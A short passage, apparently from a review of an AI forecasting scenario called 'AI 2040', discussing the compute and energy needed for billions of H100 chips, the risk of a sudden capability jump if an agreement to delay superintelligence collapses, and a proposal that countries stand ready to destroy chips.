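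Expanding computing could require a very large amount of equipment. *AI 2040* allows the United States computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an AI chip from 2022, by 2032. Binder assumes that the computing power of one H100 is roughly equal to that of a human brain. If so, these chips could do the mental work of billions of people. At 700 watts per H100, the chips alone would use 3.5 terawatts, about a fifth of the world's current energy use. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the expansion would still require many power stations.

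This creates a problem for any plan that slows AI research but lets industry grow. Davidson, quoted in the review, warns that if an agreement to delay superintelligence collapsed after years of industrial growth, developers could use all the extra chips at once, and AI might improve much faster than it would have without the delay. The reviewer is less worried, because researchers would also have learned more about making AI safe by then.

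The AI Futures Project argues that countries should be ready to destroy their own chips and each other's if the agreement fails. The limit on robots supports this plan, because a country with a large enough robot workforce could quickly rebuild the chip factories.
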